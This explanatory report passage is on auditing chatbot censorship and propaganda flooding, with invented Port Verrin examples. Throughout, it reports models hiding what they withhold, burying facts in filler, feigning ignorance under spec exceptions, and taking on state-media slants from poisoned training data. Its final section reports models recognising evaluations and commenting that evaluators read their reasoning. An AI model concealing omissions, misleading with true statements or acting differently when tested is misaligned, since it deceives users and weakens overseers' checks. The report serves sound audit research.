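Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to check their own answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the censored models judged it almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking for a confession was less reliable, and one model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

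Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used the same 90 questions to test probes they had trained to detect lies on other subjects. Given one false answer and one truthful answer, the probes ranked the false one as more deceptive at least 98% of the time for every model except the smallest. But the researchers kept only answers that a judge had scored as clearly false or clearly truthful. The probes are also meant to detect statements that a model represents as false, so even a perfect lie detector could miss an answer that misleads with true statements, such as the one about Port Verrin's regatta.

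## What does flooding look like in model answers and in the text models learn from?

Researchers can look for the gaps that deletion leaves, and they can detect flooding by the volume and repetition of the text it adds. Repetition is a sign of flooding because people who write independently rarely produce long identical passages on the same day. In an interview for Transparency and Accountability Initiative's *Do Not Censor This Blog*, Roberts explains that researchers without leaked records can sometimes identify flooding from posts that are too closely coordinated to be a coincidence.

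### Scripted news in Chinese newspapers

For *Censored*, Roberts downloaded the online editions of Chinese newspapers, measured how similar their stories were, and compared the near-matches with leaked propaganda directives. The newspapers coordinated their coverage most at sensitive times and on sensitive issues.

Roberts and three colleagues later measured the practice over a decade by counting "scripted propaganda", articles that the government writes and makes newspapers reprint with light changes (Waight, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*). According to SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a brief on the study, they collected more than 11 million articles from 46 Communist Party and commercial newspapers. They then looked for groups of similar articles that appeared on the same day in at least ten of the papers.

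Newspapers everywhere reprint agency stories, but shared weather and football reports rarely appeared in that many papers at once. The cut-off could still have included a big story that ten editors each chose to reprint, and it would have excluded any script sent to only a few papers. The researchers checked the pattern against a ground truth of more than 1,000 leaked directives.

Scripted articles rose from 6.1% of all articles in Party newspapers in 2012 to 7.8% in 2022. The share rose much more on front pages, from 6.7% in 2012 to 20.3% in 2021. Sources differ on how high it went on the most sensitive days, with 30% of articles in major newspapers according to the paper's abstract and more than 50% in Party newspapers according to SCCEI. About 41% of articles on diplomacy were scripted, compared with only 4% of those on everyday livelihood issues, so the average is a poor guide to any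 one subject.

Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, a few scripts dominated newspaper coverage of the disease because there was so little other reporting, which left readers with little else to read about it. For most of the three weeks before the lockdown of Wuhan on 23 January 2020, 708 newspapers together published fewer than 50 articles a day about the disease, and nearly all were scripted. The daily total jumped to 1,250 on 21 January and settled at 10,000 to 15,000 after the lockdown.

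### Changing the subject in Venezuela

A government can also flood a discussion without producing more posts than its opponents. In early 2014, protesters angry about crime and inflation blocked parts of Caracas and demanded the removal of President Nicolás Maduro. The Venezuelan government could not make Twitter, a US company, delete posts. *Elites Tweet to Get Feet Off the Streets* (Munger et al., 2018) examined whether pro-government legislators tried to change the subject instead.

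The researchers collected more than 100,000 tweets by 121 legislators, 65 from the governing coalition and 56 from the opposition. They used software that groups words which tend to occur together into topics, then calculated how widely each side spread its tweets across those topics each day:

topic diversity = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of a day's text that belongs to one topic, and the sum runs over all topics. A side that discussed a single topic would score 0, one that split its text equally among four topics would score 2, and one that split it equally among eight would score 3.

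Both sides had been narrowing their focus before the protests reached Caracas on 12 February. The opposition kept narrowing its focus, but the government's legislators abruptly began to discuss a wider range of subjects. They also began using more hashtags of at least 20 characters, which present a message as a topic. For example, the opposition wrote "#Nicolás", while government legislators wrote "#RodillaEnTierraConNicolásMaduro", a slogan of dedication to the president.

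The opposition posted about 40% more tweets than the government side over the whole period, so counting posts would not have revealed this strategy. A single day's diversity score would not have revealed it either, because the opposition was always the less focused of the two. The evidence is the change in each side's behaviour compared with its own earlier behaviour. That change was brief, and government legislators had returned to their earlier level of focus by about 10 April, four weeks before the protest camps came down. Munger and colleagues studied what politicians posted under their own names, and their results do not show whether the posts distracted anyone.

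### Answers that bury the facts

A chatbot can do something similar within a single answer by surrounding the facts with background, praise and caveats. Suppose a user asks what happened at the imaginary Port Verrin protests and gets this reply:

| Sentence in the reply | Does it bear on the question? |
|---|---|
| Port Verrin is a harbour city with a long shipbuilding tradition. | No |
| Like many growing cities, it produces more waste every year. | No |
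| The council takes waste management very seriously. | No |
| In May, residents marched for three days against a planned waste incinerator. | Yes |
| Modern incinerators meet strict emissions standards. | No |
| Police detained 41 people, one of whom died in custody. | Yes |
| Public order is important to everyone in the city. | No |
| Accounts of such events can differ, so it is wise to consult several sources. | No |
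| The council dropped the plan in June. | Yes |
| The city continues to balance development with the wellbeing of its residents. | No |

The reply contains every fact on the auditor's list, so a coder would label it a full answer. But a hurried reader could easily miss the death in custody, which comes in the sixth sentence, after a reassurance about emissions. Auditors could use two further measures to find answers like this.

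The first is the share of sentences that bear on the question:

relevant share = sentences that bear on the question ÷ all sentences

This reply scores 3 ÷ 10 = 30%. A three-sentence answer with the same facts and nothing else would score 100%, and an answer that only described the regatta would score 0%. Coders need a rule for background sentences, such as one explaining why residents feared the incinerator, because that would help a reader understand the march. If sentences vary greatly in length, counting words is fairer.

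The second measure is how often near-identical official phrases appear when the auditor asks the same question many times. If 18 of 20 answers end with some version of the last sentence in the table, the repetition rate is 90%. To catch small changes in wording, the auditor can compare runs of five consecutive words. "Balance development with the wellbeing of its residents" and "Balance growth with the wellbeing of its residents" each contain four such runs and share two, so a program could flag them as a near-match. The auditor would then check whether the phrase appears in the council's own publications, because it may just be a line the model often uses to end answers.

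Long answers are common for reasons unrelated to censorship. People who rate answers often prefer longer, more thorough-looking ones, so training can reward length on every subject. Background helps someone who has never heard of Port Verrin, and caveats are appropriate when accounts really do conflict. There is little evidence on length in censored models, but in Pan and Xu's study, DeepSeek gave shorter answers on sensitive subjects, not longer ones.

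Both measures therefore need matched questions about similar events. If the relevant share is 30% for Port Verrin and 35% for a similar protest elsewhere, the model is probably just wordy. If it is 80% for the other protest, something about Port Verrin is prompting the extra text. Repetition needs the same comparison, because a model that produces little random variation will repeat itself on any subject. Auditors would also have to check both measures against human readers, for example by asking people who had read the reply once whether anyone died at the protest.

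### Chinese state media in training data

Flooding can also affect a model during training. A model learns from billions of web pages, and if many of them repeat one account of an event, the model is more likely to repeat it too. Deleting other accounts strengthens the effect. Suppose 20 of 100 pages about a protest carry the official account. If censors remove 60 of the other 80, the official share rises from 20% to 50% without the government adding any pages.

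Waight and colleagues looked for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, a public dataset drawn from large web crawls. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. They compared five-word sequences in these articles with those in about 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX.

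Their measure, cosine similarity, ranges from 0 for no shared runs to 1 for the same runs in the same proportions. When no run occurs twice in a document, it works out as:

similarity = shared runs ÷ √(runs in first document × runs in second document)

If a script has 400 runs, a web page has 900, and they share 150, the similarity is 150 ÷ 600 = 0.25. The researchers counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. They set the cut-off low because web pages also contain advertisements and other unrelated text.

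More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language collection. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, from about 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. A match shows that two documents share wording, but not which one copied the other or whether both copied a third.

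Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer who excluded those sites from training would leave most of the matching text in place. That text had spread to other parts of the web, where developers can't identify its origin from the address.

Companies do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models for signs of the same material. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether it produced the other ten. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the general Chinese web. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete the phrases at substantially higher rates. The increase may partly reflect better memory for text in general, and it does not by itself show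 that state media influence the newer models' answers more.

To test for influence, the researchers gave Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, extra training on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news;
- other news from state-controlled media, on similar topics and dates;
- a random sample of Chinese web pages that excluded the other two kinds.

They then asked the original and retrained models the same 144 questions about Chinese politics and compared the answers. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese, compared with about half the time if training had made no difference. All three kinds of text moved the answers in the same direction, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The comparison with other state-controlled news makes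 it unlikely that the choice of subjects explains this.

The experiment added state media to a small model after its main training, so it shows that such text can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed those of commercial models. For evidence about commercial models, the researchers compared answers to questions asked in Chinese and English, since answers in Chinese should depend more on Chinese training text. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one asked in Chinese and one in English, after translation into a single language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, they chose it about half the time.

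Ordinary Chinese writers may also be kinder to their government than writers in English, so the state may not account for all of this gap. The researchers accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state media control best explains the results as a whole. They found a similar pattern across 37 countries, each with a language spoken mostly within its borders: models gave more favourable answers in the local language where the press was less free. This is a correlation, but it held when the researchers repeated the test with newer models.

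These studies measured how favourable an answer was, not whether it deflected, and a favourable answer may address the question directly. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been largely unintentional. The Chinese government wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and web crawlers collected the copies.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Some researchers believe Russia floods the web specifically to influence chatbots. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned that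 the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than people. The group called this "LLM grooming".

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both the figure and the explanation. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its coding rules, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

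They propose that chatbots cite the network when they encounter a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. To test this, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, with four repetitions in each place, for a total of 416 answers:

| Kind of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
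| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims found in Pravda articles | 160 | 20 |

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and only four used a Pravda link to do so. The Pravda citations all came from narrow questions, so the researchers conclude that a shortage of good information caused them, rather than successful grooming. They call the study preliminary because it covered 13 questions on one day.

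The result is good evidence that chatbots seldom repeated the network's claims when reliable coverage existed, but it is weaker evidence against flooding. Alyukov and colleagues assume that successful flooding would produce citations on all kinds of subjects, but flooding would probably succeed first where there is least competition. A flooder can also create a data void by inventing a story that reputable outlets have had no reason to cover. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes earlier research that links the two explanations, with hostile states aiming their material at data voids.

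Results depend heavily on the questions asked. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, which are subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. This figure is not directly comparable with the 5% result of 2025, because GDI deliberately chose data voids and counted contested claims as well as false ones.

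Researchers could more easily separate the two explanations by varying the amount of reliable coverage and the number of Pravda copies independently. If chatbots repeated a claim more often as the number of copies grew and reliable coverage stayed the same, flooding would have an effect of its own. If the first few copies had the full effect, the lack of other sources would be the better explanation. Each explanation could be true for different subjects.

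It also matters whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it through a web search. The citations in these tests are evidence about search. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones, though an assistant may cite a source without endorsing it. The rate did not rise before the vote, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

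### Direct answers from flooded sources

An answer shaped by flooding can pass every test for deflection. When Waight and colleagues asked "Is China an autocracy?" in Chinese, the original Llama model answered yes. The model with extra training on scripted news replied that China was a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". This answer stays on the subject and its relevant share is 100%, so a search for refusals or evasions would miss it.

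An answer may give the user no sign of where its content came from. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises a study in which the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims spread by a Russian propaganda organisation. About one in six answers supported the claims, and 52% rebutted them. The remaining 31% used the organisation's narratives without mentioning their origin.

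A developer can block known propaganda sites from a model's searches, as GDI suggests. But this would miss a claim once a more respectable page had repeated it, much as a list of government sites would miss most of the matching Chinese text in CulturaX. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users attach to posts.

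An auditor can look for influence by comparing answers with collections of known mass-produced text, using the same five-word runs. This works best when a model repeats stock phrases, and it will miss claims the model paraphrases. Asking the same question in several languages can reveal differences between the answers, but it can't show which one is correct.

A false answer also doesn't by itself show that flooding caused it. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, asked four chatbots whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister. Months earlier, fake videos had shown the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth doing so. Of the 24 answers, 11 were yes. But Claude's main example was a different musician, Serj Tankian, and the journalists could find no such criticism from him.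 Claude may have generated a plausible name instead of repeating the fake videos. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to trace the specific claim to the planted text, or show that the chatbots had answered differently before the videos appeared.

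## When is a redirecting answer concealment, and when is it help or ignorance?

Redirecting a user is sometimes the right response. Someone who writes about suicide may need a counsellor more than a direct answer, and an election office is a better source on polling places than a language model. An audit that counted every redirection as evasion would penalise these answers too. A model may also fail to address a question because it never learned the facts.

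### Crisis lines and election offices

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes examples of answers that OpenAI approves or rejects. In one example, a user writes that they have let everyone down and might kill themselves. In the approved answer, the model responds to the user's feelings, suggests contacting someone they trust, and gives the numbers of two US crisis services. OpenAI rejects an answer in which the model says it is not a therapist and then just names a hotline, and another in which it says it is uncomfortable and proposes a different topic.

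An auditor could not tell the good answer from the first bad answer by searching for a hotline, because both mention one. Only the good answer responds to what the person wrote.

Referral suits voting questions because the rules vary from place to place and a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI had ChatGPT send people who asked procedural questions, such as where to vote, to CanIVote.org, a website run by the National Association of Secretaries of State. Google went further that year and restricted election-related questions in general. Its chatbot, Gemini, replied that it was still learning how to answer them and suggested a Google search.

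CanIVote.org can help a voter find a polling place, but no election office compares the candidates' tax plans. A rule that redirects every election question therefore leaves some users with no better source than a search engine. OpenAI reported about a million referrals to CanIVote.org in the month before the election. That figure measures how often ChatGPT mentioned the site, not how many people found what they needed there.

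The 2025 *Model Spec* calls for an answer to political questions that go beyond procedure. A model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but it may not tailor political persuasion to a particular person or group. In one example, a father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. In the approved answer, the model says it can't offer tailored persuasion, then gives general arguments for the other side. OpenAI marks a flat refusal as a violation.

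### Safe-completions

A safe-completion is an answer that helps as much as the developer's safety rules allow. OpenAI introduced this approach with GPT-5 in August 2025, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasons for it.

Training a model to refuse teaches it to judge the user's intent, which is easy to disguise. Researchers asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two questions about igniting fireworks from a distance, both requesting the same technical figures. It fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise but refused outright when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

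An all-or-nothing rule also works badly in fields such as biology, where a general explanation may be harmless but a detailed one may be dangerous. Under such a rule, the developer has to either refuse to answer students or risk helping an attacker.

Safe-completion training therefore judges the answer instead of the intent. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with a brief reason and some alternatives. It then produces practice answers, each of which earns a reward:

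reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1. In an invented example, an answer with the exact fireworks figures scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. General safety guidance with a pointer to the manufacturer's data scores 0.6 and 1, so its reward is 0.6. The example shows why the model learns to offer something useful when it can't answer in full.

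To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those two models differ in many other ways. An AI grader scored the answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous prompts safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to questions related to biological weapons and similar risks, 14.7% could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

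The researchers then asked people to compare pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's safety rules:

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Same model with safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

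The reviewers' preferences are better evidence of helpfulness than the AI grader's scores. On the grader's scale of 1 to 4, a bare refusal scores 1 and an answer with concrete alternatives can score 3, so replacing refusals with alternatives raises the average almost automatically. The largest gain in the controlled comparison, more than one point, was on malicious prompts, where refusals are most common. OpenAI designed all of these tests, which measured safety and helpfulness but not whether readers could tell that an answer was incomplete.

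Some safe-completions include an open refusal. GPT-5 declined to give the fireworks figures before it offered general help, so its answer was a refusal with alternatives. But OpenAI's rules also allow a broad overview when a user asks about car thieves' methods. If the overview includes no notice that details were left out, it is an omission.

### What developers tell models to disclose

OpenAI's 2025 guidelines treat some omissions as lies. By default, a model must not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. If a local law requires the model to omit something that OpenAI's own rules would allow, each affected answer must say what type of information is missing and why.

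In a more ordinary example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. In the approved answer, the model says it can't use miles and gives the distance in kilometres. Giving only the distance in kilometres counts as a violation because it would hide the restriction from the user.

The 2025 guidelines also address deflection. When a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, OpenAI rejects an answer about the square's monuments and national celebrations because it evades the question. However, the rule against avoiding controversial topics is only a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the document, and a developer's instructions can override it even by implication.

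Some exceptions also permit concealment. If an open refusal would itself reveal dangerous or explicitly confidential information, the model should answer as though it didn't know. For example, someone might describe a way of combining three chemicals and ask whether the model knows of any use for it. A refusal could confirm that the mixture is a weapon, so in the approved answer the model says it isn't aware of any use. In another approved example, a developer has told a chatbot not to reveal which model it runs on, and the chatbot says it isn't sure. OpenAI notes that using a model to mislead people may still break its usage policies.

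OpenAI expects the exceptions for hidden information to matter very rarely, and it prefers an open refusal to a lie of omission. Because of these exceptions, though, an auditor cannot assume that "I don't know" is true, even when the model follows its developer's rules.

OpenAI has revised these guidelines since October 2025. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) announces a new structure built around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

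Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the previous one, judged them similar in philosophy and practice, and reported that the "red line principles" had not changed. In the October 2025 edition, those principles commit OpenAI to be open when it significantly changes a model's behaviour, including when it does so because of local laws. The examples above also come from that edition, so an auditor should check the current wording before accusing a model of breaking a rule.

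Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also covers disclosure. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, regardless of an operator's instructions, so they can look elsewhere, even if it doesn't say why. If it helps with only part of a task, it should say so instead of passing off a deliberately weakened answer as its best effort.

Such documents describe how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 edition that its released models do not yet fully follow the document, so an auditor still has to test the models.

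### Better service or better hiding

A redirecting answer can help people when a bare refusal would leave them with nothing. Someone who asks how to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim has a legitimate problem, and a model can decline to help with the forgery while explaining how to appeal to the insurer. Reviewers preferred such answers in OpenAI's tests, and users in the study by Zheng and colleagues found even undisclosed partial answers less frustrating than refusals. Partial answers may also be safer, because a model that can only help or refuse will sometimes help too much.

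However, the same training can hide withholding on any subject. The formula rewards whatever the developer's rules classify as safe. If those rules classified a protest as unsafe, the model would learn to say something pleasant and useful about the city instead of discussing the protest. Yuan and colleagues count a transparent, well-reasoned refusal as helpful, but transparency is only one part of a single helpfulness score, so an answer that concealed its gaps could still earn a high reward if the grader scored the rest well.

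Undisclosed partial answers also make outside scrutiny harder. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the user who receives a refusal sees it. A user who receives an undisclosed partial answer may not even know that something was left out.

The objection to a redirecting answer is that it doesn't disclose what the model is withholding. A model can still help by saying what it won't provide and then offering alternatives, as GPT-5 did with the fireworks question. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method with a similar aim, which keeps the model's refusals but makes them more explanatory and constructive. Disclosure is risky when it would confirm a dangerous guess, as in the chemicals example. That risk rarely arises with a public protest or a petition, since a user learns nothing dangerous from being told that the model won't discuss it.

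### When the model doesn't know

If a model has information only about Port Verrin's regatta, it serves a user who asks about the protests as badly as a model trained to avoid the subject does, but the remedy is different. Web search or better training data could supply missing facts, whereas a model that has the facts but leaves them out needs different training, instructions or filters.

A redirecting answer can be honest when the model lacks the information requested. In another example from the 2025 *Model Spec*, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". An MD5 hash is a digital fingerprint that is hard to work out without a program. The approved answer states uncertainty and recommends a tool that can calculate the hash, while a confident guess counts as a violation.

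Auditors should record "I don't know" answers separately from answers that decline for other reasons. Yadav and colleagues count both as complete refusals. This is reasonable for measuring how often users get no answer, but it can make a model that lacks the information look censored.

Ignorance can result from censorship, because deletions also reduce the text that models learn from. An auditor who finds that a model really lacks some information has ruled out deliberate withholding of it by the developer, but not state censorship as the reason it is missing.

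### Five checks

A redirecting answer conceals something if the model could have given the information or help, withheld it, and left the user unaware of that. An auditor can investigate with five questions:

1. **Does the answer say that it is withholding something?** It should identify what is missing. A remark that the subject is complex is not enough.
2. **Does the place it points to have what the user needs?** The auditor should open the website or call the office, because a real address may still be useless for the purpose.
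3. **Does the model treat the same topic alike for other countries or parties?** Matched questions can show this.
4. **Does the model show knowledge of the fact in reply to a neutral question?** For Port Verrin, the auditor could ask for a list of recent environmental disputes in the region without mentioning protests or police.
5. **Does a plain follow-up question get the answer?** The auditor should simply repeat what is missing, as an ordinary user might. The automated search that Liu and colleagues used to get around refusals made up to 64 attempts per request, so its success says little about what most users would obtain.

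In the first of two invented conversations, a user who has mentioned suicidal thoughts asks how much of a medicine would be fatal. The chatbot says it won't give that information because it is concerned for the user's safety, asks whether they are in immediate danger, and gives a crisis line number. In the second, a resident of Port Verrin asks how to organise a petition against the incinerator. The chatbot replies that residents may express their views in accordance with the law and recommends the municipal information office.

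Suppose that the auditor then finds the following:

| Check | Crisis referral | Petition referral |
|---|---|---|
| Says that it is withholding something | Yes, it says it won't discuss fatal amounts | No, it reads like a complete answer |
| Points to a place that has what the user needs | Yes, trained counsellors answer the crisis line | No, the office publishes planning news but has no advice on petitions |
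| Treats the topic alike elsewhere | Yes, only the phone number changes between countries | No, it gives practical advice for petitions in other cities |
| Shows knowledge when the question is neutral | Yes, it can explain that an overdose of the medicine is dangerous | Yes, it can list what a petition normally contains |
| Gives the answer after a plain follow-up | No, it declines again and continues to offer support | No, it repeats the referral |

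The last two rows are the same for both answers and suggest that neither resulted from a gap in the model's knowledge or a misread question, so both withheld something. The answers differ in the first three rows, where the crisis referral withholds openly, offers real help and applies the same rule to everyone. The petition referral does none of these things, so it is concealment.

Auditors should therefore consider which checks an answer passes rather than how many. If the chatbot had revealed the fatal amount after one follow-up, the crisis referral would have passed all five checks but been a much worse answer.

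Each check can also mislead on its own. Petition laws differ between countries, so some differences in advice are legitimate. A model that sent petitioners everywhere to an unhelpful office would pass the third check while still concealing information it could have provided. If a model gives no information in reply to a neutral question, it may lack that information, or a filter may have caught that question too. To help distinguish these cases, the auditor can ask about an uncontroversial event that received about as much coverage. If the model can describe that event, ignorance is a less likely explanation, though still possible.

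### Why the developer made the model this way

None of the five checks can show why a developer built a model that redirects people. Yadav and colleagues distinguish safety refusals from political censorship by motive. This matches what most people mean by censorship, but an auditor who sees only answers cannot observe motive. King and colleagues had a similar difficulty with 50c posts, because knowing that officials had written them was not enough to determine whether their purpose was distraction or routine propaganda.

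The petition referral could have several causes. Liu and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why Chinese-developed models refuse more political requests than a narrow concern with organising would require, and the same reasons could apply to deflection:

- Developers may be unsure what the rules forbid and restrict too much, because allowing prohibited content would cost them more than withholding permitted content.
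- Safety training on harmful requests may have made the model wary of anything that looks similar.
- The training data may have contained mostly official language about petitions.

Liu and colleagues' classification test suggested that simple confusion between criticism and organising was unlikely to be the cause, but they could not separate these three causes. A developer might also want to protect users from arrest in a country where petitioning is risky. A model trained for that purpose could warn the user about the danger, but failing to warn them would not prove a political motive.

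An auditor can still report that the model could explain how to organise a petition but withheld the advice for one city and did not disclose this. To claim that the developer intended to suppress petitions, the auditor would need evidence from the developer, such as training instructions, internal messages or a confirmed system prompt.

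## Where does the comparison between censors and models fail?

A platform's censors act on what other people have written, whereas a model writes the answer itself. Most of the other differences between censors and models follow from this, and some help the auditor.

### No original to compare

When King and colleagues found that a post had disappeared, they already had a copy. A model that withholds an answer has usually never written the full version, so the auditor has to infer what is missing from a substitute, such as the answer to a matched question, another model's answer or a list of facts. Because any of these can be wrong, the auditor can only estimate deflections and cannot count them as King and colleagues counted deletions.

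Auditors can sometimes compare a filtered answer with an unfiltered one. Some Chinese chatbots begin to display an answer before a filter removes it, so an auditor can keep the original by recording the screen. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can also run the model without the provider's filters and compare the two sets of answers.

### Private conversations

Researchers could download millions of Chinese social media posts because anyone could read them. Conversations with chatbots are private, so auditors have to write the questions themselves and cannot tell how often real users get a deflection. Suppose a model deflects 40% of questions about protests, but only one question in 1,000 is about a protest. Users would get a deflection about protests once in 2,500 questions. An outside auditor can measure the 40%, but only the developer has the records that show how often users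 ask about protests.

Auditors also have more to test because conversations with models are private. Liu and colleagues point out that platform censors decide what people may publish, whereas a model's restrictions also affect tasks such as drafting, translating and organising. A person who gets no help with a leaflet may never print it, so there will be no deleted leaflet for anyone to find.

### Bursts and versions

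Posts meant to distract a crowd on a platform have to appear while the crowd is paying attention. King and colleagues could therefore treat the timing of the bursts of 50c posts after the Shanshan riots as evidence of their purpose. A model answers one person at a time and can deflect a question about a protest just as easily ten years later, so an auditor can't infer purpose from timing in the same way.

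The nearest equivalent is a change between versions of a model. An auditor can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and save the full answers with the date and, if the provider discloses it, the version. If deflections on protest questions rise from 5% to 30% between one Monday and the next, while the rate on control questions stays level, the auditor has dated the change to within a week. The auditor may then be able to connect it with a new release, an instruction or a government campaign.

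China's internet regulator ran one such campaign, against the "abuse of AI technology", from April to July 2025. According to its public report, quoted by Pan and Xu, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and two other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. An auditor who had put the same questions to these companies' models in March and August could have checked whether the answers changed. But an ordinary product update in those months could also have changed the answers, so the auditor would want to compare these models with ones the campaign did not cover.

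Starting an audit late is less of a problem with open models. Nobody can go back to 2013 and submit another post to Weibo, but anyone who kept a copy of an old open model can still test a better question on it, even two years later. Commercial developers withdraw old versions, so auditors of those models have to rely on answers that someone collected while the versions were available.

### Habits that nobody assigned

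Government offices in Zhanggong assigned 50c posts to their employees, and the leaked emails recorded the work. A model's habit of changing the subject can arise from raters' preferences or the training text without anyone ordering it, so even a complete leak of a developer's emails might not contain an order to deflect. This makes motives harder to establish than they were for King and colleagues.

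Auditors can sometimes find out at which stage of training a behavior arose. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compares the base version of Qwen2.5, which had only learned to continue text, with the finished version, which had also learned to follow instructions. The researchers trained the base model to imitate the finished model's internal activity on harmless prompts. The imitation carried over to other subjects, but the two models still differed sharply on politically sensitive questions about China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such difference under the same procedure.

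This is good evidence that Qwen's sensitivity to these subjects comes from its later training and not just from the web pages it was first trained on. The paper also calls the behaviour "deliberately installed", which the experiment cannot show. Later training includes examples and ratings from people, who may avoid a subject out of caution or habit even if their employer never told them to.

### Asking again

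The clearest advantage auditors of models have is that they can easily repeat tests. King and colleagues needed a newly written post for every test. An auditor can ask a model the same question thousands of times, then change a single word and ask again, without publishing anything or making a human censor suspicious.

A user who notices a deflection can also ask again at once, which makes it easier to get past than a deleted post. Auditors should therefore record the first answer and the answer to a plain follow-up separately. A model that deflects 30% of first questions but only 5% of follow-ups is only a small obstacle for people who ask again. If both rates are 30%, asking again doesn't help. The first rate still applies to everyone who believed the first answer.

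### Models that recognise a test

Censors were unlikely to recognise King and colleagues' test posts as tests, because native speakers had written them to resemble real posts. A language model, however, may recognise that it is being tested, and newer models do so more often.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, December 2026). In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

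The 96% figure is how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it believed this or behaved differently. The figure also comes from an alignment test, and such tests often stage unusual situations to see whether a model will misbehave. A question about what happened at a protest looks much more like one from an ordinary user. Auditors therefore shouldn't assume that Mythos 5.2 would suspect a test in 96% of political conversations, and they have even less reason to assume this of a Chinese-developed model.

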